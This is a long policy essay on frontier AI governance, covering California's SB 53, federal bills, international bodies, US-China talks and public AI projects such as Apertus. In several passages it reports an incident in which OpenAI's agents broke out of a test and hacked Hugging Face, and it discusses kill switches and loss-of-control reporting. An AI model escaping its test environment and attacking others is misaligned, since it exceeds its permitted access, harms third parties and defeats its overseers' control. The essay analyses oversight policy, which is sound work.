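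California can enforce SB 53 only if it learns of violations. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, which leaves the state to rely on the press, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. The Office of Emergency Services' first yearly report on incidents is due on January 1, 2027. If it lists very few, the reason could be that few occurred, that companies hid them, or that the law's definition excluded them.

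### How much the law leaves to companies

SB 53 specifies which subjects a large lab's framework must cover, but not how safe its models have to be. A lab that promises little therefore has few commitments it could violate. It can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Four leading labs have already weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points, according to a recent index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, cited by KQED.

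Europe also depends on input from companies. Independent experts wrote the code of practice, but they took comments from more than 1,000 participants and held separate workshops with the companies that build the models.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends California's approach. It argues that legislating early may lock in bad rules, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions for now and makes them disclose evidence that can inform stricter rules later. This is a good argument if the state actually collects the evidence, but in its first big test, the law didn't require OpenAI to send any. Experts on such questions also change employers often. One of the report's writers now works for the California emergency office, and another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has joined Anthropic.

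California has begun to add the verification. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that created a framework for independent AI audits and a state registry of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Later that month he asked state agencies how to extend incident reporting to loss of control, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The governor's office published the recommendations on November 18 in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They would cut the 15-day reporting deadline to 48 hours, let officials order an emergency shutdown, and allow limits on the use of AI to design AI.

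The recommendations also address who picks the auditor. A METR employee told state senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so that the labs keep working with them. The state might assign and license auditors instead, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. This would fix a weakness in both the Accord and the Illinois law, which let the company choose its auditor. But the recommendations are not binding, and Newsom will soon leave office.

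OpenAI wants a stronger law too. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that in August the company asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, though it had declined to support the bill before Newsom signed it. An expert told Fortune (2026) that this change could also hinder OpenAI's competitors. That may be true, but the law's failure to cover those models is still a real gap.

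### The bills before Congress

No federal law regulates frontier models specifically. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that Congress had as of December 4, 2026. Each would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

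- **The FRONTIER Act** has no binding federal safety standards. In the version introduced in July, the government would license independent organizations to assess companies, and the commerce secretary could suspend a company's development work in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised the bill.
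- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would create a licensing system. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organizations would do the testing.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before any use, internal or external. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended things their models did to third parties. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gained new abilities.

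Axios compares the agency Dario Amodei wants, which could block releases from its first day, to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which has to certify an aircraft design before airlines can fly it. The comparison is useful partly because of the FAA's mistakes. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking, a practice congressional investigators criticized after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people. An AI agency with the power to block releases could still end up relying on the labs to tell it which ones to block.

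A power to block releases also comes too late for some dangers. The most capable model in the Hugging Face attack had not been released, so nobody would yet have asked the agency to approve it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed four steps, the last of which was approval of releases. In the earlier steps, companies would submit a risk assessment before each large training run, improve their security, and let auditors check how data centers were using their chips. Of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to this proposal because it covers models that a company uses only internally.

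Another bill may be too narrow to cover an attack like the one OpenAI disclosed. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after that disclosure, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. But it covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The attack began during a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released.

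### Can legislatures keep up?

Critics are right that Congress is slow. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who introduced the FRONTIER Act with Trahan, called the process "frustratingly slow" in September. By then, 11 related AI bills had passed a House committee, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Even after a bill passes, its rules can take time to apply. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act became law, but most of the act would take effect 18 months later. If Congress passed it in the summer of 2027, companies would have until about the end of 2028 to comply with those provisions.

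States have moved faster, but they have lost time too. In 2024, Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill that would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have sped up state policy by about two years.

Legislatures can reduce the problem by writing the duty into law and leaving the details to an agency. New York's new office can write rules as models change. California's Department of Technology has to review the main definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes, and its review doesn't have to cover the list of reportable incidents.

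But an agency needs people who understand the models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns that requiring models to pass a federal test before release would be only as effective as CAISI's capacity to run the tests. It also notes that there are only about five frontier labs, so government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. That favors the SAFE AI Act's approach over the other two bills, provided Congress pays for the testing. Without that funding, the government will have to either delay models it hasn't tested or let them through.

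### Fifty sets of rules, and China

Large developers so far face three similar state laws, in California, New York and Illinois, though companies often complain that they might have to obey 50 different ones. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). A lab can hardly avoid all three, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the result essentially a national framework. The differences are manageable. For example, a lab that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's normal deadline, though it has to file the report more than once.

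The complaint would be stronger if states adopted conflicting tests or design rules. But the White House also opposed Utah's HB 286, which would have added little conflict because it used the same thresholds and 15-day deadline as California's law. *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the administration called the bill "unfixable" in February and that it died in the state senate. The original FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding their own duties on audits and incident reports. Trahan's revision would set a federal minimum and let states go further. This would keep some variety between states but protect people if the federal rules turned out to be weak.

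President Trump's argument about China is stronger the more a law would slow American labs. Publishing a framework or reporting a hack within 72 hours doesn't delay a model. A 30-day review before release would make customers wait a month, but the lab could keep training its next model in the meantime. The SAFE AI Act's limits on how fast abilities grow would slow the research itself, so the argument is strongest against those limits.

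Laws can cover some foreign models too. The EU's rules apply to any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. But neither the EU nor the US can make a Chinese lab limit what it trains in China.

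## Would international institutions do better?

Even the strictest bill before Congress would do little to restrict what Moonshot, the company behind Kimi K3, trains in China. Agreements between American officials and American labs have the same limit.

They also exclude most of the people at risk. A runaway agent could shut down a hospital in Nairobi as easily as one in Chicago, but Kenyans don't elect Congress and have no part in CAISI's testing agreements. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said that AI's future "cannot be decided by a handful of countries", according to The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. An international institution could in principle bind foreign labs and give other countries a say, but powerful countries would have to accept it first, and they refused a similar idea for the atomic bomb.

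### The plan to control atomic energy

In early 1946 the American secretary of state asked a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, to work out a policy on the international control of atomic energy. The committee asked five consultants to draft it. They included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and several business executives, according to an introduction to the Department of State's *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946). The group was as elite-led as any AI commission, but it proposed removing the technology from the control of every government, including its own.

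The consultants didn't think inspectors alone could stop a country from secretly making bombs. They wanted the UN to set up an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every activity with a military use. It would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would be left with all of them if the system collapsed. Los Alamos National Laboratory explains that the authority would also do advanced research, because a body that only enforced rules would know too little to recognize new threats. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages.

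Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the UN that June, made it tougher. His main change, described in the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, was "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. He also wanted the process to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States gave up anything comparable.

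Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and work out how to check compliance afterward. He also insisted on keeping the veto. At the end of December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still failed, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The Soviets tested their first bomb in August 1949.

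Better drafting probably wouldn't have saved the plan. Stalin had begun a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, and the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko's later view that Stalin would never have given it up. Many American officials didn't want to give up their bombs either. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, identify two deeper problems:

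- **Staging.** Somebody has to go first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviets would have revealed their resources while the Americans still had their bombs and could walk away.
- **Inspection.** Inspectors who see enough to reassure one side may see enough to endanger the other. Stalin regarded foreigners with wide access to Soviet territory as a threat in themselves.

### How far the precedent applies

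Both problems apply to AI. An inspector who could confirm that a data center wasn't training a forbidden model might also learn how the permitted one worked. Opening its data centers first would reveal how many advanced chips China had, while the United States would risk exposing its labs' unreleased models by doing the same.

In some ways AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons were. Businesses everywhere already depend on it. Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that a country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can reliably retaliate, but nobody can see a similar plateau for AI.

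But training a frontier model takes a lot of equipment. Belfield estimated in 2024 that the largest training run of 2030 might use five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people. Many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on only one to three companies, while each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control has at least six manufacturers. An agency could therefore watch the largest data centers without owning the whole industry, which the atomic authority would have owned.

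This advantage may not last. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 10^25 in two years. Inspectors who watched only the largest training runs would miss it. Belfield accepts that such improvements would weaken his case.

Despite the failure of 1946, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957 with limited safeguards, and by 2024 it had 178 member states. Its model agreement on inspections dates only from the early 1970s. The precedent suggests that rivals do accept inspectors, but late and for only part of the problem. Eleven years passed between Baruch's speech and the start of the IAEA, and a similar delay would put an AI agency in 2037.

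### The United Nations in 2026

The UN has two new bodies for AI, and neither can regulate it. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel, co-chaired by Yoshua Bengio, in 2025 to assess the evidence. After the attack on Hugging Face, the panel called for stronger protections (Legit.ng, *AI CEOs warn UN council of dangers posed by unchecked artificial intelligence*, 2026). The Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives governments a place to discuss rules.

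On September 23, 2026, the Security Council heard from Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face. Bengio told the members they faced a threat "that none can contain alone", according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Amodei made the most specific requests. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), he asked for agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better ways to verify compliance, and international reporting of serious incidents.

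Altman also asked for international standards and fast incident reports, and said that labs in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that both companies had released new models in the week or so since their leaders called for a slower pace. The releases don't make the two men insincere, but they suggest that such appeals change little without rules to enforce them.

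President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The next day, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, repeated this to the Council and added that international dialogue must not "drift towards global governance", according to News' *US ‘totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence’* (2026).

Kratsios's argument was mostly about accountability. He said that Americans' elected representatives would make rules for Americans, and that other countries should do the same for their own people. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* quotes him as saying that a global regulator would not secure a prosperous future. He has a point, because voters can't remove a UN official, and many of the governments that would supervise a global regulator were never freely elected. But Congress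 has passed no law on frontier models. A country that follows his advice can also ban a dangerous model from its own market but can't stop someone abroad from using that model against it.

The Journal's *‘We will slow down as much as necessary’* reports that Guterres called for a multilateral framework with "credible and independent oversight". France also asked for an international framework, and China's ambassador supported stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN. China risks little by saying so while the United States is certain to refuse, so nobody knows how China would respond to a request to inspect its data centers. In 1946 both sides kept negotiating partly for propaganda.

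Britain is trying a smaller forum. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. The G20 includes both the United States and China, which makes it more useful than a group of allies, but it has no inspectors and can't pass laws.

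Andy Burnham, the prime minister, has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This order is risky because Britain could end the year with neither if the G20 failed to agree. Passing a law on incident reports first would give British diplomats a tested policy to offer other G20 members.

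### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for their first talks devoted to AI risks, which produced little. That November, President Biden and President Xi declared that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, writes that the statement took more than a year to negotiate, even though hardly anyone would argue for the opposite.

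Contacts resumed after Anthropic announced Mythos. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a government dialogue on AI. After they met again at the White House in September, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel is meant to keep an accident or misunderstanding from becoming a national security crisis. VOA (2026) reported that shortly before the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, the channel was still not operating and the two sides relied mainly on direct contact between senior officials.

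Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the Shenzhen talks would work out how to exchange warnings and share ways of testing advanced models. The results seem to have been vaguer. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said the leaders had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's account referred to keeping AI "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. Nobody seems to have announced since then that the incident channel is working.

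The channel would be valuable if it worked. If an American lab's agents escaped from a test and got into a Chinese bank, Chinese officials might mistake this for an attack by the American government and retaliate. A prompt warning, along with technical records that China could compare with its own, might prevent that.

American officials can pass on to Beijing only what a lab has told them, and no federal law sets a deadline for telling the government about an incident like the Hugging Face attack. Slow reporting inside either country would delay warnings between the two governments. The warning system for labs that the Super Intelligence Force has promised to build could therefore matter as much as the diplomacy.

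### Technical exchange or negotiation

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, advise the two governments to keep their ambitions low. Experts would regularly tell each other how they test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and how they reduce the risks. The two sides would not trade concessions. Export controls on chips, China's open-weight models and Chinese access to American models would stay off the agenda.

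They also want each delegation to combine senior officials with technical experts. The Americans sent mainly specialists to Geneva, while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation turned to politics and trade.

Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, goes further and calls for sustained talks between senior officials, modest at first. He compares the task to the decades of work on nuclear arms control, but doesn't think governments can simply copy that approach for AI. Like Kissinger and Allison, he notes that AI is harder to count than missiles and that companies lead its development. He adds that the same model can speed up medical research or help kill people.

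The two positions are closer than they look, since both allow for a slow start and cite the 2024 nuclear statement as progress. MacCarthy and Schonander stress that each country had its own reasons to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, so the leaders only had to negotiate when and how to say so. Sullivan stresses that even this negotiation was hard.

Technical exchange suits dangers that each country wants to reduce regardless of what the other does. If Chinese scientists learn a better way to stop a model from helping terrorists make a virus, Americans are safer too, and nobody has to verify a promise. Exchange is not suited to slowing a race, because the United States and China, like the imaginary companies Alder and Birch, might both prefer a slower pace and still not slow down on their own. Only a negotiated agreement with some way to verify compliance could change that. Exchanges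 between experts are probably the best place to start, but they would have to lead to the kind of talks Sullivan wants before either country accepted a limit on its labs.

Track II dialogues, the unofficial talks that Kissinger and Allison favored, have kept leading thinkers from both countries in contact. Sullivan calls them valuable but no substitute for talks between governments. People outside government can test ideas that would embarrass a diplomat and can keep meeting when official talks stop, but they can't commit a government to anything. The one joint statement on AI and nuclear weapons came from official negotiation, and the public record doesn't show how much the unofficial talks helped prepare it.

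### American-led designs

Altman has proposed a middle way, an international forum led by the United States that would certify advanced AI. The certificate would be little more than a recommendation unless members kept uncertified models off their markets, which would give foreign labs a strong reason to apply.

The forum would also have to decide whom to certify. Belfield describes an earlier proposal for a body that would certify countries' regulation, much as international aviation bodies do, and contrasts it with an agency that inspects individual companies and data centers. Certifying countries takes fewer inspectors, but it relies on each government to be honest about its own labs.

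Belfield examines four institutions that could build on one another:

1. **National regulation.** Each government adopts Belfield's series of steps leading up to approval of releases.
2. **An International AI Agency.** Modeled on the IAEA, it sets common safeguards, monitors whether countries follow them, and helps to spread the benefits of AI.
3. **A Secure Chips Agreement.** Countries that make advanced chips sell them in large quantities only to countries that follow the agency's safeguards.
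4. **A US-led allied public-private partnership.** The United States, its allies and leading companies pool their money to train frontier models together, in highly secure data centers.

The chips agreement would give the agency a penalty that a UN body would normally lack. Chips become outdated quickly, so a country can't stockpile enough to ignore the rules for long. Sellers would record each chip in a registry, and auditors would check a sample. A server could also help check a chip's location by sending it a coded question and timing the answer, which can't travel faster than light. A chip registered in Amsterdam but smuggled to Shanghai, about 8,900 kilometers away, would need at least 59 milliseconds to answer a server in Amsterdam, far longer than a chip in Amsterdam would need.

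Belfield compares the allied partnership with a private project and a purely American one on seven qualities. He ranks the partnership best on five, including safety, legitimacy and the risk of misuse, second on security, and last on feasibility. These are his own judgments, and some depend on how much power the allies would really have. He expects the American government to make the decisions and notify or consult its partners, who could complain or leave. His closest comparison is the F-35 fighter program, in which allies share the cost but the United States gets the first and fullest access.

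An institution is meaningfully multilateral if its leading member sometimes has to obey a rule it dislikes. By this test, the allied partnership would mostly extend an American arrangement abroad, though the allies would have some bargaining power because the chip supply depends on companies in the Netherlands and Taiwan. The International AI Agency could pass the test if it inspected American data centers on the same terms as other countries'. Altman's forum could pass if other members could refuse a certificate to an American lab. He told the Security Council that no one country should use the most powerful models to impose its worldview, but a forum in which only Washington could refuse certificates would make it easier for the United States to do so.

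Allies have already felt the effects of depending on American decisions. By July 2026, Project Glasswing had spread to 15 countries, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. Yet in mid-July, after lifting its June controls on Fable 5, the American government was still limiting the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users, and no foreign government had a vote in that decision.

The closest existing arrangement to a chips agreement is Pax Silica, an American-led group that works on AI supply chains. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. China objected to what VOA paraphrased as "closed, exclusive groupings". Belfield also expects his agency to leave China out, because of espionage, the export controls and general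 hostility. Excluding China would make the agency easier to create but would defeat much of its purpose, which was to bind developers that American law can't reach.

### How the options compare

| Option | Membership | Verification | Speed | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Accord and CAISI testing | Mostly American labs | Auditors the companies choose; government testers | Weeks or months | No stated penalty |
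| An AI agency under the UN | Potentially every country | Inspectors, if countries admit them | Probably years | The United States and China could veto Security Council action |
| The Manchester Compact | G20 members that agree | "Independent checks", with details to come | Perhaps 2027 | Probably none |
| US-China talks | Two governments | Mostly each side's own intelligence | Fast for warnings, slow for agreements | Retaliation, or an end to cooperation |
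| Allied partnership with chip controls | The United States and its allies | Chip registry, audits and inspections | Years, though export controls exist already | Loss of access to chips |

The most damaging objection to an international agency is that the countries it most needs can refuse to join or obey. Baruch spent months fighting the veto, but critics at the time pointed out that the veto hardly mattered, because the only real sanction against a great power that broke the treaty would be the threat of war. Likewise, a UN vote could not close an AI data center in Texas or Inner Mongolia if the US or Chinese government objected, and years of negotiation could give either government an excuse to delay domestic rules.

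National arrangements have an equally awkward problem, because even a perfect American system would protect people only until a developer outside it built a model that was just as dangerous. Export controls can delay that, and American testers can help prepare defenses, but judging by Kimi K3, the delay may be short.

National rules would still make an international agreement easier to reach. Inspectors from abroad would have little to check in a country whose own government didn't know which models its labs were training, or when one had escaped. Even without an international agreement, the United States could require its labs to report both. It could then offer to exchange this information with China.

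## Would publicly owned or publicly directed AI do better?

Laws, treaties and standards bodies would restrain the frontier labs but leave the most capable models in private hands. People who want to change that often call for public AI, a term they sometimes stretch to cover three separate ideas:

- **Public ownership.** A government, university or other public body owns the computers, the models or both.
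- **Public-utility rules.** Companies keep what they own, but the law limits how they may use it, as it has long done with railroads and electricity suppliers.
- **Public participation.** People affected by AI help to decide how, or whether, anyone uses it.

Public ownership and public direction of AI can exist separately. A government could own a powerful model without consulting anyone about it, and nurses could win a veto over a program that a private company owns.

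### The national security case

In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, September 2024), Vanderbilt law professor Ganesh Sitaraman and former White House official Alex Pascal argue for combining public ownership with utility rules. They want the government to build data centers, run its own cloud computing service, train models on it, organize public data and hire many more AI specialists, while private labs continue to operate.

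Sitaraman and Pascal worry most about dependence, because a government with only one or two suppliers has to accept their prices, failures and sometimes politics. They cite Elon Musk, who acknowledged withholding his Starlink satellite service to thwart a Ukrainian attack. If the government could do some of the work itself, contractors would have to offer better terms, and officials would be better at judging what they were buying.

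Sitaraman and Pascal also expect public AI to widen the range of research. Technology companies have spent billions of dollars working out which videos and advertisements to show people, and far less on improving veterans' benefits, because there is little money in it. Safety research gets less funding for the same reason. Sitaraman and Pascal want public employees and independent researchers to have their own frontier models to build and test.

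Their last argument is that if someone builds a superintelligence, the first people to deal with it should be public employees in a closed, classified facility, not engineers whose company wants to release a product. The government already has decades of experience guarding nuclear weapons and disease samples.

The utility rules are meant to keep the private market competitive. Structural separation would stop a company from owning both essential infrastructure and a business that depends on it. American law once barred railroads from owning companies whose goods they carried, because a railroad that owned a coal company, for example, could overcharge rival coal companies for shipping. For AI, the law might separate chipmakers, cloud providers and model developers, so Google would probably have to break itself up. Nondiscrimination rules would make these businesses serve all customers on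 equal terms. Sitaraman and Pascal would also restrict foreign ownership.

### Lockwood's reply

In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Glenn Lockwood calls much of this ignorant of how the industry works. He used to work on government supercomputers as a contractor and now works in AI infrastructure, so he knows both sides, but he also earns his living from the industry he defends.

Lockwood's best point is about staff. Sitaraman and Pascal hope for "more affordable mission-driven staff", and he replies that leading AI specialists are not affordable. He argues that the government would have to pay them more than it pays the president, and would also need a clear mission and a workplace that good engineers would tolerate. He is right about the people who train frontier models. His argument is weaker for the people who evaluate those models, because they need to be good but not the best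 in the world.

The government needs such people more than it did in 2024. Obligations under federal AI contracts rose from $675 million in 2024 to $7.2 billion in 2026, according to Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026*. GAO's *Agencies Should Collect and Apply Lessons Learned to Improve Future Procurements* (2026) distinguishes purchases that agencies direct from those that vendors drive. An agency without its own specialists will struggle to judge whether a vendor's idea is good.

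Lockwood is also right that no government can do without private suppliers. Chip designers everywhere rely on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and much of the software for training models is open-source work that companies, universities and governments share. He points out that the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation (NSF) have built national supercomputers for decades through contractors. But the public system he attacks, "from silicon to data centers to applications", is more extreme than the one in the paper, whose list of investments starts with data centers.

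The government also depends on some suppliers more than others. A chipmaker can refuse the next order, but the government keeps the chips it has already bought. A lab that sells access to a model over the internet can withdraw it overnight, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 when the Commerce Department restricted the model. Lockwood doubted that a major technology company would ever withhold a critical product over a political disagreement. Anthropic came fairly close to doing so when it refused to drop two restrictions for the Pentagon, although it offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

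Lockwood's argument is weakest on containment. He wrote that the labs' security was at least as thorough as that of classified data centers and that the industry was not "carefree and reckless". RAND had judged earlier in 2024 that the highest level of security was not yet possible, and in 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked another company. Sitaraman and Pascal were right to worry, but their remedy lets public employees encounter a superintelligence first only if the government builds it first, and Lockwood's point about staff makes that unlikely. Putting government evaluators inside the labs, as the SAFE AI Act would, is a more realistic way to have public employees present.

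Lockwood objects to regulating AI companies like utilities, asking how anyone can see "little competition" in such a fierce race. Model developers do compete fiercely in 2026, but chipmakers and cloud providers face less competition, so the case for utility rules is stronger for them. Lockwood also warns that AI companies, unlike electricity suppliers, could move abroad.

Neither side deals with a conflict between nondiscrimination and security. If Anthropic had been obliged to serve all customers equally in April 2026, it would have had to offer Mythos to everybody or nobody, rather than to selected defenders first. A workable rule would let a company turn customers away on published security grounds and let those customers appeal. Such a rule would also have helped organizations that Project Glasswing left out.

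### What Switzerland built

Apertus is a useful test of what a public body can do. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released the model in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They published the weights, the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data, so outsiders can check every step (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Apertus*). They also excluded websites whose owners had opted out of AI training.

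Swisscom (2025), a telecommunications company that contributed to the project, says the public investment in Apertus and related models was over 10 million GPU hours, plus money from the board that oversees the two universities. A GPU hour is one AI chip working for an hour. At an assumed rental price of $2 to $3 per GPU hour, the computing would be worth $20 million to $30 million, while a frontier training run can cost $1 billion.

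The larger model took about 6.7 × 10^24 operations to train, roughly a fifteenth of the 10^26 threshold in the American state laws. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that 4,096 chips could repeat the training in about 90 days. If all 10,752 chips in the Alps supercomputer worked at the same efficiency and did nothing else, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 17 months, and by then the model would probably be out of date.

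Apertus partly answers one of Lockwood's taunts, that he would love to see a government laboratory with one of the world's ten largest supercomputers fully train a model with a trillion weights. Alps is in the top ten, and the Swiss finished training their model, but it has only 7% as many weights. The project also confirms his point about suppliers. The chips came from Nvidia and the network from HPE, and the Swiss engineers needed industry's help to fix faults that were crashing their machines.

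Apertus has had respectable results but is well short of the frontier. Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reported in September 2026 that people had downloaded the model more than four million times, and that its community lead knew of at least 70 outside deployments. The canton of Ticino has chosen it to translate administrative documents, including sensitive papers from its migration office. Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, had not yet used it for a client. A specialist at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, estimated that it was about two years behind the best American models when it launched. In programming, mathematics and reasoning, the original version is well behind even open-weight models of similar size.

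In July 2026, the developers released version 1.5 of Apertus, which can understand images and audio. One of the project's leaders said that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies", according to the supercomputing center CSCS (2026).

Judged by its own aims, Apertus supports Sitaraman and Pascal's argument about the range of research. About 40% of its training data is in languages other than English, and it covers 1,811 languages, including Romansh, which few companies have a commercial reason to include. Ticino can also translate private documents without sending them to a commercial provider. But researchers can learn little from a model two years behind about the newest dangers, such as agents good enough at hacking to escape their tests.

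### American plans

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers access to computing, data and models. NSF started it as a pilot in January 2024. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that it served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. It was due to expire in January 2026, but Government Executive (2026) says NSF is now making it permanent.

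NSF has awarded $35 million over five years for an operations center in San Diego, which covers coordination, a website, training and support. Much of the computing has to come from others. NSF counts more than 25 private partners, and OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the first. Sitaraman and Pascal complained in 2024 that NAIRR was not truly public because it depended on the dominant companies, and NSF has kept that model. Who owns the machines hardly matters to a biologist who needs a month of computing, but it matters more to someone who wants to study a partner's failures, since the partner could stop contributing.

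The federal government has been spending more on buying AI and less on studying it. Its spending on AI research was set to fall by $523 million in fiscal year 2026, to $1.8 billion, according to GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors*.

California has done less. SB 53 also calls for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing service that a 14-member consortium is supposed to design. According to the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, the consortium can't form until the legislature provides money. The plan is due by January 1, 2027, and the California Government Operations Agency's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code* lists the deadline but no report. Lockwood had asked what would happen to public AI infrastructure when Congress failed to pass a budget, and CalCompute has had trouble with funding before building any infrastructure.

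### Power, not progress

The AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group, describes the dispute over AI as "a fight about power, not progress". It wants workers and communities to help shape the rules whether or not the state owns any models. It would also like to see some public-centered innovation that doesn't use AI.

AI Now prefers bans that are easy to understand and enforce, such as bans on using AI to deny health insurance claims or using surveillance data to set prices and wages. It argues that audits and risk assessments have often strengthened the leading companies, and that they work only if regulators have plenty of staff. It still wants independent testing throughout a model's life, and would keep general-purpose models out of the military, nuclear plants and the power grid until they pass traditional safety engineering tests. It would also give councils of affected people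 a say in whether an organization uses a system at all.

Clear bans work better for harms that people can describe in advance than for dangerous abilities. A law can forbid a model from helping to make a virus, but somebody still has to test whether it would. AI Now also gives little support to the view that catastrophic risks deserve priority, and complains that talk of them is often remote from people's daily lives. But a leaked pathogen would also affect workers who have lost wages to an algorithm, even though they may well agree with that complaint.

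### Participation in practice

Workers have already tried some of this. The examples that AI Now gives, mostly in a chapter by the labor specialist Andrea Dehlendorf, differ in how much power the participants had:

- **Kaiser Permanente.** Nurses stopped the hospital company from introducing software that, they said, underestimated how sick patients were and how many nurses they needed. Kaiser had to set up an oversight committee.
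- **Pennsylvania.** A union of state workers agreed with Governor Josh Shapiro in 2025 on a worker board to oversee generative AI tools in public services. The agreement also requires human involvement at every step and checks for discrimination.
- **Hollywood.** Writers and actors went on strike in 2023 and won contract terms that give them some protection from AI.
- **Data centers.** Local campaigns in the Netherlands and Chile led to pauses in construction.

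The Kaiser case is the clearest example of participation changing a decision, though the account comes from the nurses' union. The Pennsylvania agreement is better evidence of what workers can negotiate than of what a worker board achieves. In each case people had some leverage, such as a contract, a strike or influence over a local permit. A panel that could only offer advice might have had much less effect.

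None of these groups was judging a frontier model's ability to hack or design a pathogen. Nurses can see when software makes a mistake about a patient, but they can't observe a model inside a lab in the same way, and some of the evidence is secret. That is a good reason to let specialists run the tests, but not to let them decide how much risk to accept.

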